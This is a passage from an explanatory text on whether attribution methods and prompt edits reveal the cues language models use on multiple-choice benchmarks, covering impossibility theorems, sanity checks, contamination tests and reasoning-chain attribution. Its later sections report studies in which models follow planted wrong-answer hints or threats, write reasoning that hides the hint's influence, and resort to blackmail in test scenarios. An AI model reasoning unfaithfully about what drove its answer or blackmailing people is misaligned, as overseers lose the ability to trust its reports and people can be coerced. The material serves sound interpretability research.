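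Attribution methods can agree with one another without being faithful to the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input on features inside GPT-2 Small. For a small neural classifier trained on those features, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed the features directly and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted, and in which direction. The attribution scores correlated with the size of this effect at no more than 0.28, and with its direction at −0.16 to −0.03. Part of the gap may exist because the methods explained the classifier's output, while the edits changed GPT-2's. Even so, methods can share an error, especially if they all use gradients.

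Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with nearly the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. Both attributions may be correct, since the models may reach the answer in different ways. A heatmap from an open model is therefore weak evidence about a closed model, even if both have the same benchmark score.

### Randomising the model

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing those weights with random numbers should change an explanation of the network. Adebayo and other researchers turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they compared a normal model with one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature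 Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods for images, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

The same check is easy to run on a language model. If "photosynthesis" still has the highest score after randomisation, that score probably reflects the word itself or the attribution method rather than anything the model learned about plants.

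However, the result of the check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient method both passed the modified checks. Passing also proves little, because a program that assigned new random scores every time would produce different heatmaps when the weights changed, and so would pass.

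### The impossibility theorems

Some attribution scores cannot show whether a cue mattered, even when calculated perfectly. Suppose two models receive the photosynthesis item with the professor's hint for A. The table gives invented margins of A over B for prompts that always include the options and the instruction.

| Other parts present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Stem | +1 | −3 |
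| Hint | +4 | 0 |
| Stem and hint | +1 | +1 |

Both models answer A on the full prompt, and in both, the Shapley value is −1 for the stem and +2 for the hint. Without the hint, Model 1 still answers A, but Model 2 switches to B. No analysis of the Shapley values could reveal this difference, because they are identical for both models.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a general result of this type. It applies to methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output's change from the reference. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

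The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. For example, the user may want to distinguish models that ignore the feature from models that respond to it. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies any decision rule to them. Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a response, and specificity its worst-case chance of correctly finding none. Then

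sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip reaches 1 without looking at the model.

The proof assumes that the reference inputs include values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains models that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units satisfy this second assumption.

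A single feature that is 0 in the reference and 1 in the actual input illustrates the idea behind the proof. Completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0). If the output rises by 4 from 0 to 1, the score is 4, whether the output is flat, rising or falling near 1. Two models can also behave identically near 1 and have different scores because their outputs differ at 0. In general, one can produce any desired score by changing a model only outside the range.

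The result does not apply to ordinary gradients if the range is small enough, because a gradient measures exactly how the output responds to a tiny change. This helps little with the professor's line, because deleting a sentence is not a tiny change.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used five attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing.

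The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A line that is either present or missing has only two values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the two-model example, although the same problem arises there.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and finds that scoring features in groups can avoid it. In the two-model example, scoring the stem and the hint as one group would give a correct joint score of +1 for both models, but would not show what the hint did.

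Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its purpose. For multiple-choice tests, this means a good result on film reviews does not justify trusting the same method on MMLU.

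Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to define the question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. In their experiments, they measured the true sensitivity to a feature by running the model on 20 copies of an input that differed only in that feature. In the two-model example, one additional run without the hint is enough to show whether the hint changed the answer. Model 1's margin stays at +1, and Model 2's falls to −3.

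## What does editing the prompt show that attribution does not?

Editing the prompt shows directly whether a particular cue changes the model's answer. It works on closed models, and it can test cues that a heatmap shows poorly, such as an option's position or a relation among the options. Its main weakness is that it tests only cues someone has thought of. Attribution can help find more cues to test, although the cues it finds may be only slightly better than random ones.

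### The direct test

The experimenter changes only one feature of the prompt and compares the model's answers to the two versions. If the model chooses a different option, that is a *flip*. If the model's logits are available, the experimenter also calculates the *margin shift*, which is the margin with the cue minus the margin without it.

For a single item, editing the prompt can be the same calculation as leave-one-out. In the eight-version example, deleting the professor's line flips the answer from A to B, and the margin shift of +4 equals the line's leave-one-out score. But leave-one-out deletes every part in turn, even if the remaining text makes little sense. An experimenter testing a particular cue can write a natural replacement, add text, or reorder or swap options, and then repeat the edit on hundreds of items.

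Swapping an option can test whether the model relies on a relation among the options. In the photosynthesis item, carbon dioxide has the longest name and is the only compound. If the model relied on carbon dioxide being the odd one out, then replacing helium with sulphur hexafluoride, a compound with an even longer name that has nothing to do with photosynthesis, should shrink carbon dioxide's margin over oxygen. As a control, we replace helium with neon, which changes an option but leaves carbon dioxide the odd one out. Carbon monoxide would be a worse replacement than sulphur hexafluoride because it is a more tempting wrong answer, so the margin might shrink because the question had become harder.

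MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is an example of edits with side effects. Its developers used language models to write additional distractors. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", but one of the new distractors, "does not change", is also correct, so a model that switches between the two has changed its answer without making an error.

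### Flips and margin shifts

Counting flips requires only the model's answers, but it registers no influence when an edit changes the answer probabilities without changing the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) criticises an earlier test of models' explanations for this reason, and instead measures how much the probabilities change. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. With two options, this equals the size of the change in either option's probability.

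The table shows two invented items with a hint for A, with probabilities that cover only A and B.

| | Margin of A over B without the hint | Margin with the hint | Margin shift | Change in P(A) | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | −6 | −2 | +4 | 12 points | No |
| Item 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 24 points | Yes |

The hint's influence is four times as strong on item 1 as on item 2, but only the answer to item 2 flips, because the model was already close to switching on that item. Whether an answer flips therefore depends on both the strength of the cue and how weakly the model preferred its original answer.

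A model can also get a high flip-based score only because its answers rarely flip. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score for whether a model's explanations mention an edit. An item counts against the model only if the answer flips and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If 10 of 1,000 answers flip and no explanation mentions the edit, the model still scores 99%.

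### Hints from different sources

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) audited four models using hints much like the professor's line. The 5,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro and IndicMMLU-Pro, with 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered every question under 11 conditions, giving 220,000 answers in total.

One condition was the plain question, and another added a neutral sentence about the question coming from an evaluation set. Seven conditions added a claim that someone had chosen a particular wrong option, for example "A subject expert chose option X." The last two endorsed the correct option. Each question used the same wrong option in all seven misleading conditions, so differences between these conditions can't come from one wrong option being more tempting than another.

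Ravikiran and Vohra report that, across all models, those that answered correctly without the hint switched to the named wrong option 41.1% of the time when an expert had chosen it and 12.5% when most people had. The table also gives rates for sources with a stated accuracy.

| Model | Expert | Most people | Source correct 20% of the time | Source correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
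| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

The switch rate counts only questions the model originally answered correctly, and this restriction makes a large difference. Across the four kinds of source without a stated accuracy, GPT-5.4 gave the named wrong option 21.4% of the time, but its switch rate was 10.1%. Many of its matches with the hint were mistakes it might have made anyway.

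Gemma followed a source described as 90% accurate far more often than one described as 20% accurate, while Qwen followed both about equally. An attribution score on the hint in a single prompt could not reveal this difference, which appears only when the stated accuracy changes. The edits still don't show whether a model was wrong to follow a source. On a question with ten options, even a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing, so its choice is weak evidence for that answer.

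Accuracy was about the same with the neutral sentence (49.9%) as with the plain question (49.2%). However, Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often the neutral sentence made a model switch to the wrong option that the hints named. Without that figure, the smallest switch rates are hard to interpret. For example, Claude's rate was 1.3% when the hint's source was another AI assistant, which might be ordinary variation in its answers.

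The published uncertainty is also larger than it should be for 5,000 questions. Gemma answered 59.4% of the plain questions correctly, which should leave nearly 3,000 for measuring its switch rate. But its 95% confidence interval for the expert hint, 60.4% to 71.1%, is as wide as one would expect from about 300 questions. Even with that few, the gap between the expert and the majority would be far too large to be due to chance.

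Models switched more often on difficult questions. In English, the switch rate over the four kinds of source was 6.6% on questions that the other three models all answered correctly, and 27.8% on questions that all three got wrong. Models may have smaller margins on difficult questions, which would explain the difference, but the audit recorded only answers, not margins.

### Accuracy can hide flips

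A model's accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added a fifth option to 3,000 questions from MMLU, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and HellaSwag. The new option was an instruction to choose it, with a reason such as an expert's endorsement, a bonus or a threat. When the reason appealed to authority or credibility, GPT-5 mini's accuracy stayed at 76.1%, although its rate of flips from right to wrong was 6.2%. Other answers must have changed from wrong to right to offset these.

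Threats had the largest effect across the 12 models, with an average flip rate of 19.8% and an average accuracy loss of 10.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, became more accurate under all four types of pressure, rising from 79.8% to 86.8% with appeals to authority or credibility. One possible explanation is that answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, and the longer list of options may have changed how often the model kept to the format. The misleading option is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge. Repeating the test with a fifth option that contains no instruction would show how much of the change comes from the instruction.

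### Removing the question

If a model still picks the right option when the stem is missing, something in the options or in its memory must be helping it. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 open models and six benchmarks in *Does Question Really Matter?*. The paper's subtitle uses "attribution" to mean finding the causes of a bias, not scoring tokens.

The models had between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and most scored well above chance without the question. InternLM 2.5 7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are very similar, all the models scored close to chance.

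Cao and colleagues then made further edits to find out why. Shuffling the options barely changed average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (38.37% to 38.19%), so the models weren't simply favouring positions that happened to hold the correct option. They also kept the correct option but replaced the three wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. The accuracy of Qwen2 72B fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, whereas a model that chose the correct options because they were common phrases should still have chosen them.

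Cao and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised particular combinations of options. This is plausible, but replacing the distractors also destroys every relation among the options. If the new distractors in the recycling item included a juice bottle, the soda can would no longer be the only drink container. A model also couldn't infer the missing question from three unrelated options. Memorisation, an odd-one-out cue or inference of the question could therefore each explain the drop in accuracy.

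The strongest evidence for memorisation comes from a training experiment. Cao and colleagues trained a model on the test items of 15 subjects and left out another 15 subjects from the same benchmark as a control. The table shows the model's accuracy when it was not shown the question.

| Model and benchmark | Subjects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Trained on | 30.8% | 63.1% |
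| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Left out | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | Trained on | 33.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | Left out | 32.0% | 34.4% |

Accuracy rose far more in the subjects the models had seen than in the others, which suggests that they mainly memorised items rather than learning a general trick. The gain of almost 9 points on the other MMLU subjects suggests that Llama 2 learned something general too. The experiment shows that models can reach high accuracy without the question by memorising items, but not that the 17 original models did so, because their training data are unknown.

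*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), by contrast, rules out memorisation as the explanation for accuracy without the question, using prompts that a model could answer only from memory. One such prompt contains the question and four copies of the correct option, and the model has to give the letter that was originally correct. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Shuffling the options had little effect in Cao and colleagues' experiment, so a model that had memorised anything must have remembered the text of the answer, and it could still fail a test that asks for the original letter. The two papers also tested different sets of models, which could be contaminated to different degrees.

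Cao and colleagues turned their test into OPD, a detector of contaminated items. It removes the question, shuffles the options four times and flags an item if the model picks the correct option in at least two of the four orders. They tried it on a model trained on 5,000 HellaSwag items, with 5,000 MMLU items as the clean set. OPD found 84.7% of the contaminated items, and 76.4% of the items it flagged were contaminated.

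These figures imply that it also flagged about 26% of the clean items, which is how often four independent random guesses would include at least two correct ones. The comparison is also confounded because the contaminated and clean items come from different benchmarks, whose answers may not be equally easy to guess from the options.

When Cao and colleagues removed all items that OPD flagged for any of the 17 models, average accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 22.77 percentage points. Some of that drop would occur even without contamination, because deleting items whose options point to the correct answer leaves a larger share of items whose options point to a wrong one.

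### What success without the question means

Balepur and colleagues count a correct answer from the options alone as a shortcut only if the model can't also guess the question. They applied this rule to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, accuracy without the question was 83%, but only 6% of items had a shortcut. The highest rate was 23%, on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense.

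The exact rates are uncertain. A language model judged whether the guessed question matched the real one, and its verdicts on shortcuts agreed with human labels for 82% of 271 items. The models also guessed the question only after choosing an answer, so a match doesn't prove that they inferred the question first. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore treats the reasoning that models write when they see only the options as soft evidence.

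Shortcuts seem to have had little effect on the ordinary test, which includes the question. Ten models averaged 77% both on items with a shortcut and on the rest, and removing the shortcut items did not change the models' ranking. On TruthfulQA, the models averaged 60% on shortcut items and 78% on the rest.

Contamination had a less consistent effect than Cao and colleagues' conclusion might suggest. On MMLU, the ten models scored 85% on items that Balepur and colleagues found online and 75% on the others. But the models scored higher on the online items in only four of the 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, where almost half the items were online, the models scored 76% on those items and 78% on the rest.

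These comparisons are between different items, which may also differ in difficulty or clarity. Editing an item lets us compare two versions of it, which avoids that problem. But removing the whole question shows only that a model can find the answer without it, not that the model answers this way when the question is present. Swapping helium for sulphur hexafluoride tests this better, because the prompt still includes the question and only the suspected cue changes.

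### Minimal pairs

Edits can also show where in the text the model reacts to the change. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, used pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They avoided attribution methods because they consider these methods unstable and potentially misleading.

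Prins and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The model gets a pair right if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. To check whether it was right for the expected reason, they also compared perplexity token by token and calculated what share of the difference came from the words that distinguish the two prompts, here "herself" and "himself". If the differences at all tokens added up to 10 and those words contributed 6, their share would be 60%.

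The study covered four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and five tasks. In a control task that replaced one word in a list of nonsense words with a real word, the real word produced most of the difference, as expected. The distinguishing words accounted for at most half of the difference in two grammar tasks, but sometimes for all of it in a task about ambiguous sentences. High accuracy was not associated with these words accounting for a high share of the difference.

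The measurements by Prins and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the models also rely on cues other than the expected ones, though it may be true. A changed word can reasonably affect how predictable the later words are. In one of their pairs, either the rich or the poor are "really ignorant about how to handle the money they do have". A competent reader might also find the end of the sentence more surprising in one version than in the other. Prins and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have to judge such sentences as a whole.

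The method would need some adaptation for a multiple-choice test, because it measures how well the model predicts the prompt, not which option it chooses. It also needs the probability of every token in the prompt, so it isn't suitable for a closed model that returns only answers.

### Does attribution find better edits?

Researchers can use attribution scores to find parts of the prompt that might matter, then edit those parts to test whether they do. Mudrakarta and colleagues worked this way in 2018 when they built misleading phrases from high-scoring words. But the scores are useful for this purpose only if high-scoring words turn out to matter more often than words picked at random.

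Chen and Besenk (2026) made that comparison in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. In metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, so any change in the output suggests a fault. Chen and Besenk tested four small text classifiers on film reviews, news topics and reports from software projects on GitHub.

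In one set of edits, they selected a word either at random or by its attribution score, and a language model removed it or replaced it with a weaker word, such as "good" for "superb". In another, the language model inserted a distracting word from texts the classifier had misclassified. Two automatic checks discarded edits that changed the meaning too much or read unnaturally. The table shows the share of edits that passed these checks and changed the classifier's output, averaged over the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset.

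| Edit | Guided by attribution | Random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or weaken a word | 4.63% | 3.91% | 0.005 |
| Insert a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% | 0.252 |

Attribution helped with removal in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the gain was less than one percentage point. It made no significant difference for insertion. The attribution method was a version of leave-one-out that masks each word instead of deleting it. Chen and Besenk chose it because it had produced the most flips when they deleted words from texts in the same datasets, so even this small gain may be somewhat overestimated.

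Chen and Besenk emphasise a much larger number. They report 2.30 times as many verified failures with edits written by a language model as with mechanical edits, such as deleting a word or putting a distracting word in front of the text. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how well the edits were written and is weak evidence about the value of attribution.

The checks on the edits made more difference than the attribution scores. When Chen and Besenk directly deleted high-scoring words from film reviews, 17.57% of the edits changed DistilBERT's output, but only 1.71% both changed it and passed the checks. Most of the apparent failures came from damaged text or a changed meaning. The checks were imperfect. In a human-reviewed sample, 74% of the removals written by a language model were fluent and kept the right label, compared with 19% of the direct deletions.

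The approach found some convincing spurious cues. In one case, deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Others are more debatable. For example, the classifiers for GitHub reports often depended on the word "bug", which is surely relevant to whether someone is reporting a bug.

None of these classifiers answered multiple-choice questions, and the largest had only half a billion parameters. In a short film review, randomly chosen text is also likely to include the cue. Attribution might be more useful when most of the prompt is irrelevant and a random choice would rarely include it.

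### Checking attribution scores against flips

Edits can also show how often an attribution method is right about a cue. Suppose an experimenter adds a hint to 1,000 multiple-choice items, and the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. The attribution method then scores each part of the prompt for every item, and it flags the hint if no other part scores higher. The experimenter can then compare the flagged items with the 200 whose answers changed.

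| | Hint flagged | Hint not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Answer did not flip | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of flips that the method flagged, 160/200 or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are flips, 160/400 or 40%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-flips that the method flagged, 240/800 or 30%.

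Most of the method's flags are on answers that the hint didn't change, though an analyst who saw only the recall would probably trust it. The method is still better than chance. Flagging 400 items at random would catch about 80 of the 200 flips, for a recall of 40% and a precision of 20%.

Precision also depends on how common flips are. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers had flipped, a method with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 40 of them along with 285 answers that had not flipped, giving a precision of 12%. A method that looks acceptable with a strong planted hint could therefore produce mostly false alarms on a benchmark where few answers depend on a cue.

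However, the hint may still have influenced an answer that doesn't flip. The margin may have moved without crossing zero, as in item 1 of the earlier table. The hint may also name the option the model would have chosen anyway, so it can strengthen the answer but not flip it. And if the experimenter deletes the hint to test its effect, a second hint that favours the same option can keep the answer the same.

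Suppose the experimenter therefore counts an item as influenced if the hint shifts the margin towards the hinted option by at least 1. All 200 items that flipped meet this condition. Among the items that didn't flip, 150 of the 240 flagged items and 50 of the 560 unflagged items also meet it. The method flagged 310 of these 400 influenced items.

| Definition of influence | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
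|---|---|---|---|
| The answer flipped | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| The margin shifted by at least 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 15% |

The attribution scores are the same in both rows, but the method looks far more precise in the lower one. A validation should report both, with a threshold that the experimenter sets before seeing the results.

Answers can also flip for reasons unrelated to the hint. If a neutral sentence of the same length makes 30 of the 1,000 answers flip to the same options, then roughly 30 of the 200 flips may be due to ordinary sensitivity to wording. The experimenter can't tell which 30 from a single run, and so may fault the attribution method for missing a hint that had no effect.

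### Steps in a combined study

A study that uses attribution to look for unknown cues and edits to test them could proceed as follows.

1. Divide the benchmark's items at random into an exploration set and a test set. With thousands of words to choose from, some will look suspicious by luck, and only items that played no part in the search can show whether the pattern is real.

2. Score the exploration prompts with two attribution methods that work differently, such as integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. The target should be the margin between the chosen option and a rival that stays the same throughout. Words that score highly under both methods on many items are the best suspects, but the list should also include cues that have no tokens, such as an option's length.

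3. For each suspected cue, write down which option it should favour and which edit would remove it. This has to happen before anyone runs the edits.

4. Make several versions of each test item: the original, one without the cue, and a neutral control that changes a similar amount of text but leaves the cue in place. Present every version in several option orders, and update any letters that the text mentions. A person should check a sample of the edits to make sure that the correct answer is still correct.

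5. Record flips away from the predicted option and the margin shift for each version, always following the option's text and not its letter. The cue's effect is the change it produces beyond that of the neutral control.

6. Repeat the test with randomly chosen words or phrases of similar length. If attribution's suspects pass no more often than these, the scores didn't help, even if some of the suspects turn out to be real cues.

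Testing each suspected cue on 500 items takes 8,000 runs, because each item has four versions (including the random edit) and each version is run in four option orders. If the model being evaluated is closed, the researcher can look for cues on an open model and run only the edits on the closed one. This works because a suspected cue can come from any source, as long as the edits test it on the model being evaluated.

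## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give an answer letter. That reasoning largely determines the letter, so an attribution of the letter points mostly to the model's own words. To find a spurious cue, researchers have to trace the influence further back, from the reasoning to the prompt.

### Why attribution stops at the reasoning

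Suppose a model receives the photosynthesis item with the professor's line and writes:

1. The question is about the gases that plants exchange with the air.
2. Plants need oxygen to release energy from sugar, so they have to take it in.
3. The answer is A.

Sentence 2 is true, but it describes respiration instead of photosynthesis, and nothing in the text mentions the professor. Suppose the margin of A over B just before the letter is 12. If we delete the professor's line but keep the reasoning, the margin might fall only to 11.5, because sentence 2 still favours oxygen. The line's leave-one-out score is then 0.5, even if the model would never have written sentence 2 without that line.

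We could instead delete the line and let the model reason again. This measures the line's whole effect, but the reasoning varies from run to run even with the same prompt, so we would have to compare how often the model answers A over many runs with and without the line.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keep the reasoning fixed but score every generated sentence, not just the answer. An ordinary attribution method measures how much each sentence depends on all the text before it. Negative scores become zero, and dividing by the total turns the rest into shares that add up to 1. For the example, the shares might look like this (invented numbers, leaving out the options and the instruction):

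| Generated text | Stem | Professor's line | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The answer depends on the professor's line only through the two generated sentences. Sentence 2 gets 0.6 of its credit directly from the line and another 0.3 × 0.1 through sentence 1, for a total of 0.63. The line's share of the credit for the answer is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.51, and the stem has the remaining 0.49. A method that used only the bottom row and ignored the generated sentences would give the stem all the credit.

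With the shares in a matrix A, and I as the identity matrix, the general formula is

total influence = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A covers direct influence, A² covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested passing credit through the reasoning on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using scores from five ordinary attribution methods. One test used mathematical word problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. *Coverage* was the proportion of real sentences whose score came within 50% of an equal share. For Qwen 3 4B, passing credit through the reasoning raised coverage from 0.19 to 0.44 when the scores came from deleting sentences. With integrated gradients, coverage didn't improve on either 8-billion-parameter model.

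Coverage assumes that every real sentence deserves about the same credit, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Walker and Ewetz also removed prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. The graph beat the simpler approach in every comparison, by 16% on average on the word problems and 11% on two other datasets. None of the tests used lettered options or a planted hint.

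Two of the method's rules would cause problems on a test item. The first sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sign that the stem counted against A. We would want that information if the model followed the professor to a wrong answer. Walker and Ewetz defend the rule because negative scores make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph. The second requires the shares to add up to 1, so the graph attributes a sentence entirely to earlier text even if the model would have written it from memory whatever the prompt said.

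### Learning which attention to trust

Scoring dozens of reasoning sentences is expensive if each one needs many runs of the model. AT2, one of the methods in the hidden-password test, was designed to reduce this cost. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that some attention heads track the information a model uses much better than others. AT2 therefore gives each head h its own weight:

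score(source) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(source)

Here attentionₕ is the head's attention to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the output tokens. To learn the weights θₕ, the researchers hid a random half of the tokens, measured how the probability of the output changed, and adjusted the weights until the scores predicted these changes. They used 2,000 training examples and hid tokens 32 times in each, for a total of about 64,000 runs. After this training, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

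In a test on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 attributed the model's final response to its reasoning and to any text it had received. AT2 predicted the effects of deletions better than gradients or plain averages of attention did. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear formula to each response, which takes at least 32 runs per response. AT2 weights learned on general reasoning problems worked about as well as weights learned on the task itself.

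AT2 is useful for finding the decisive sentence in a long chain of reasoning, but it explains only the last step. It might give sentence 2 a high score without showing that the professor's line led to that sentence. AT2's scores could in principle fill in a graph like Walker and Ewetz's, though Walker and Ewetz left methods of this type out of their comparison.

Both methods also treat the reasoning as fixed. They can show which parts of the prompt made that reasoning likely, but not whether the model would have reached A some other way without the hint.

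### Where in the reasoning a hint acts

Researchers can answer that question by resampling, which means having the model write the rest of its reasoning again from a chosen point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* on MMLU questions with hints almost identical to the professor's line. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint named a wrong answer and made the model give that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

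They then added the chain, one sentence at a time, to a prompt that didn't contain the hint. After each addition, they let the model finish the reasoning 100 times and counted the hinted answers.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model didn't immediately abandon the borrowed reasoning, even though its prompt no longer contained the hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, these models often begin a correction with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

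Some of the rise would occur without any hint. The researchers chose chains that ended in a particular wrong answer, and a model becomes more likely to give that answer as it receives more of such a chain. Transplanting unhinted chains that ended in the same wrong answer would show how much of the increase is due to the hint. The gradual rise is still a problem for highlighting. In the photosynthesis example, sentence 2 has nearly all the effect, but if real hints act through dozens of slightly biased sentences, no single one will stand out.

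Deleting one reasoning sentence is also a limited test of its influence, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. In a different experiment, on scenarios in which a model can resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning until a sentence's content no longer reappeared, then compared the model's decisions with and without that content. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. So a sentence that reads like the reason for an answer may not have contributed to it.

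### Separating the hint from the reasoning

The transplant can also divide a hint's effect into two parts. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combine each prompt with each chain of reasoning and measure the probability of the hinted answer. With invented numbers:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
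| Prompt without the hint | 5% | 60% |
| Prompt with the hint | 20% | 80% |

The *direct effect* is the effect of the hint when the reasoning stays the same, 20% − 5% = 15 points. The *indirect effect* is the effect of the changed reasoning when the hint is not in the prompt, 60% − 5% = 55 points. In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. The remaining 5 of the total 75 points come from an interaction between the hint and the changed reasoning.

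Zaman and Srivastava calculated the direct and indirect effects for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using only reasoning that did not mention the hint. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt gave the answer in a metadata tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. A token attribution that holds the reasoning fixed would therefore probably underestimate the influence of the black squares more than that of the metadata tag.

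### Do models mention the hint?

If a model's reasoning always acknowledged the cue, for example with "the professor says A, so I will choose A", nobody would need attribution to find it. *Lie to Me* measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. A hint counted as influential if the model's answer switched to the wrong option that the hint favoured. Two procedures then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for typical phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

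| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key from a break-in | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer that the automatic grader expects | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stanford professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
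| Favoured option moved to position A | 3% | – | – |

The switch rates come from the published counts, although the paper's text ranks the professor's hint above the grader's. Overall, Claude classified 69.7% of the influenced answers as acknowledging the hint, and the other procedure classified 82.6% that way.

The results from Claude and the search differ most for the professor hint. The search counted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Models apparently often mentioned the professor and then presented their own argument. A mention may be enough for someone looking for an unknown cue, because it shows which line to test, but finding out why the model chose A requires Claude's stricter standard.

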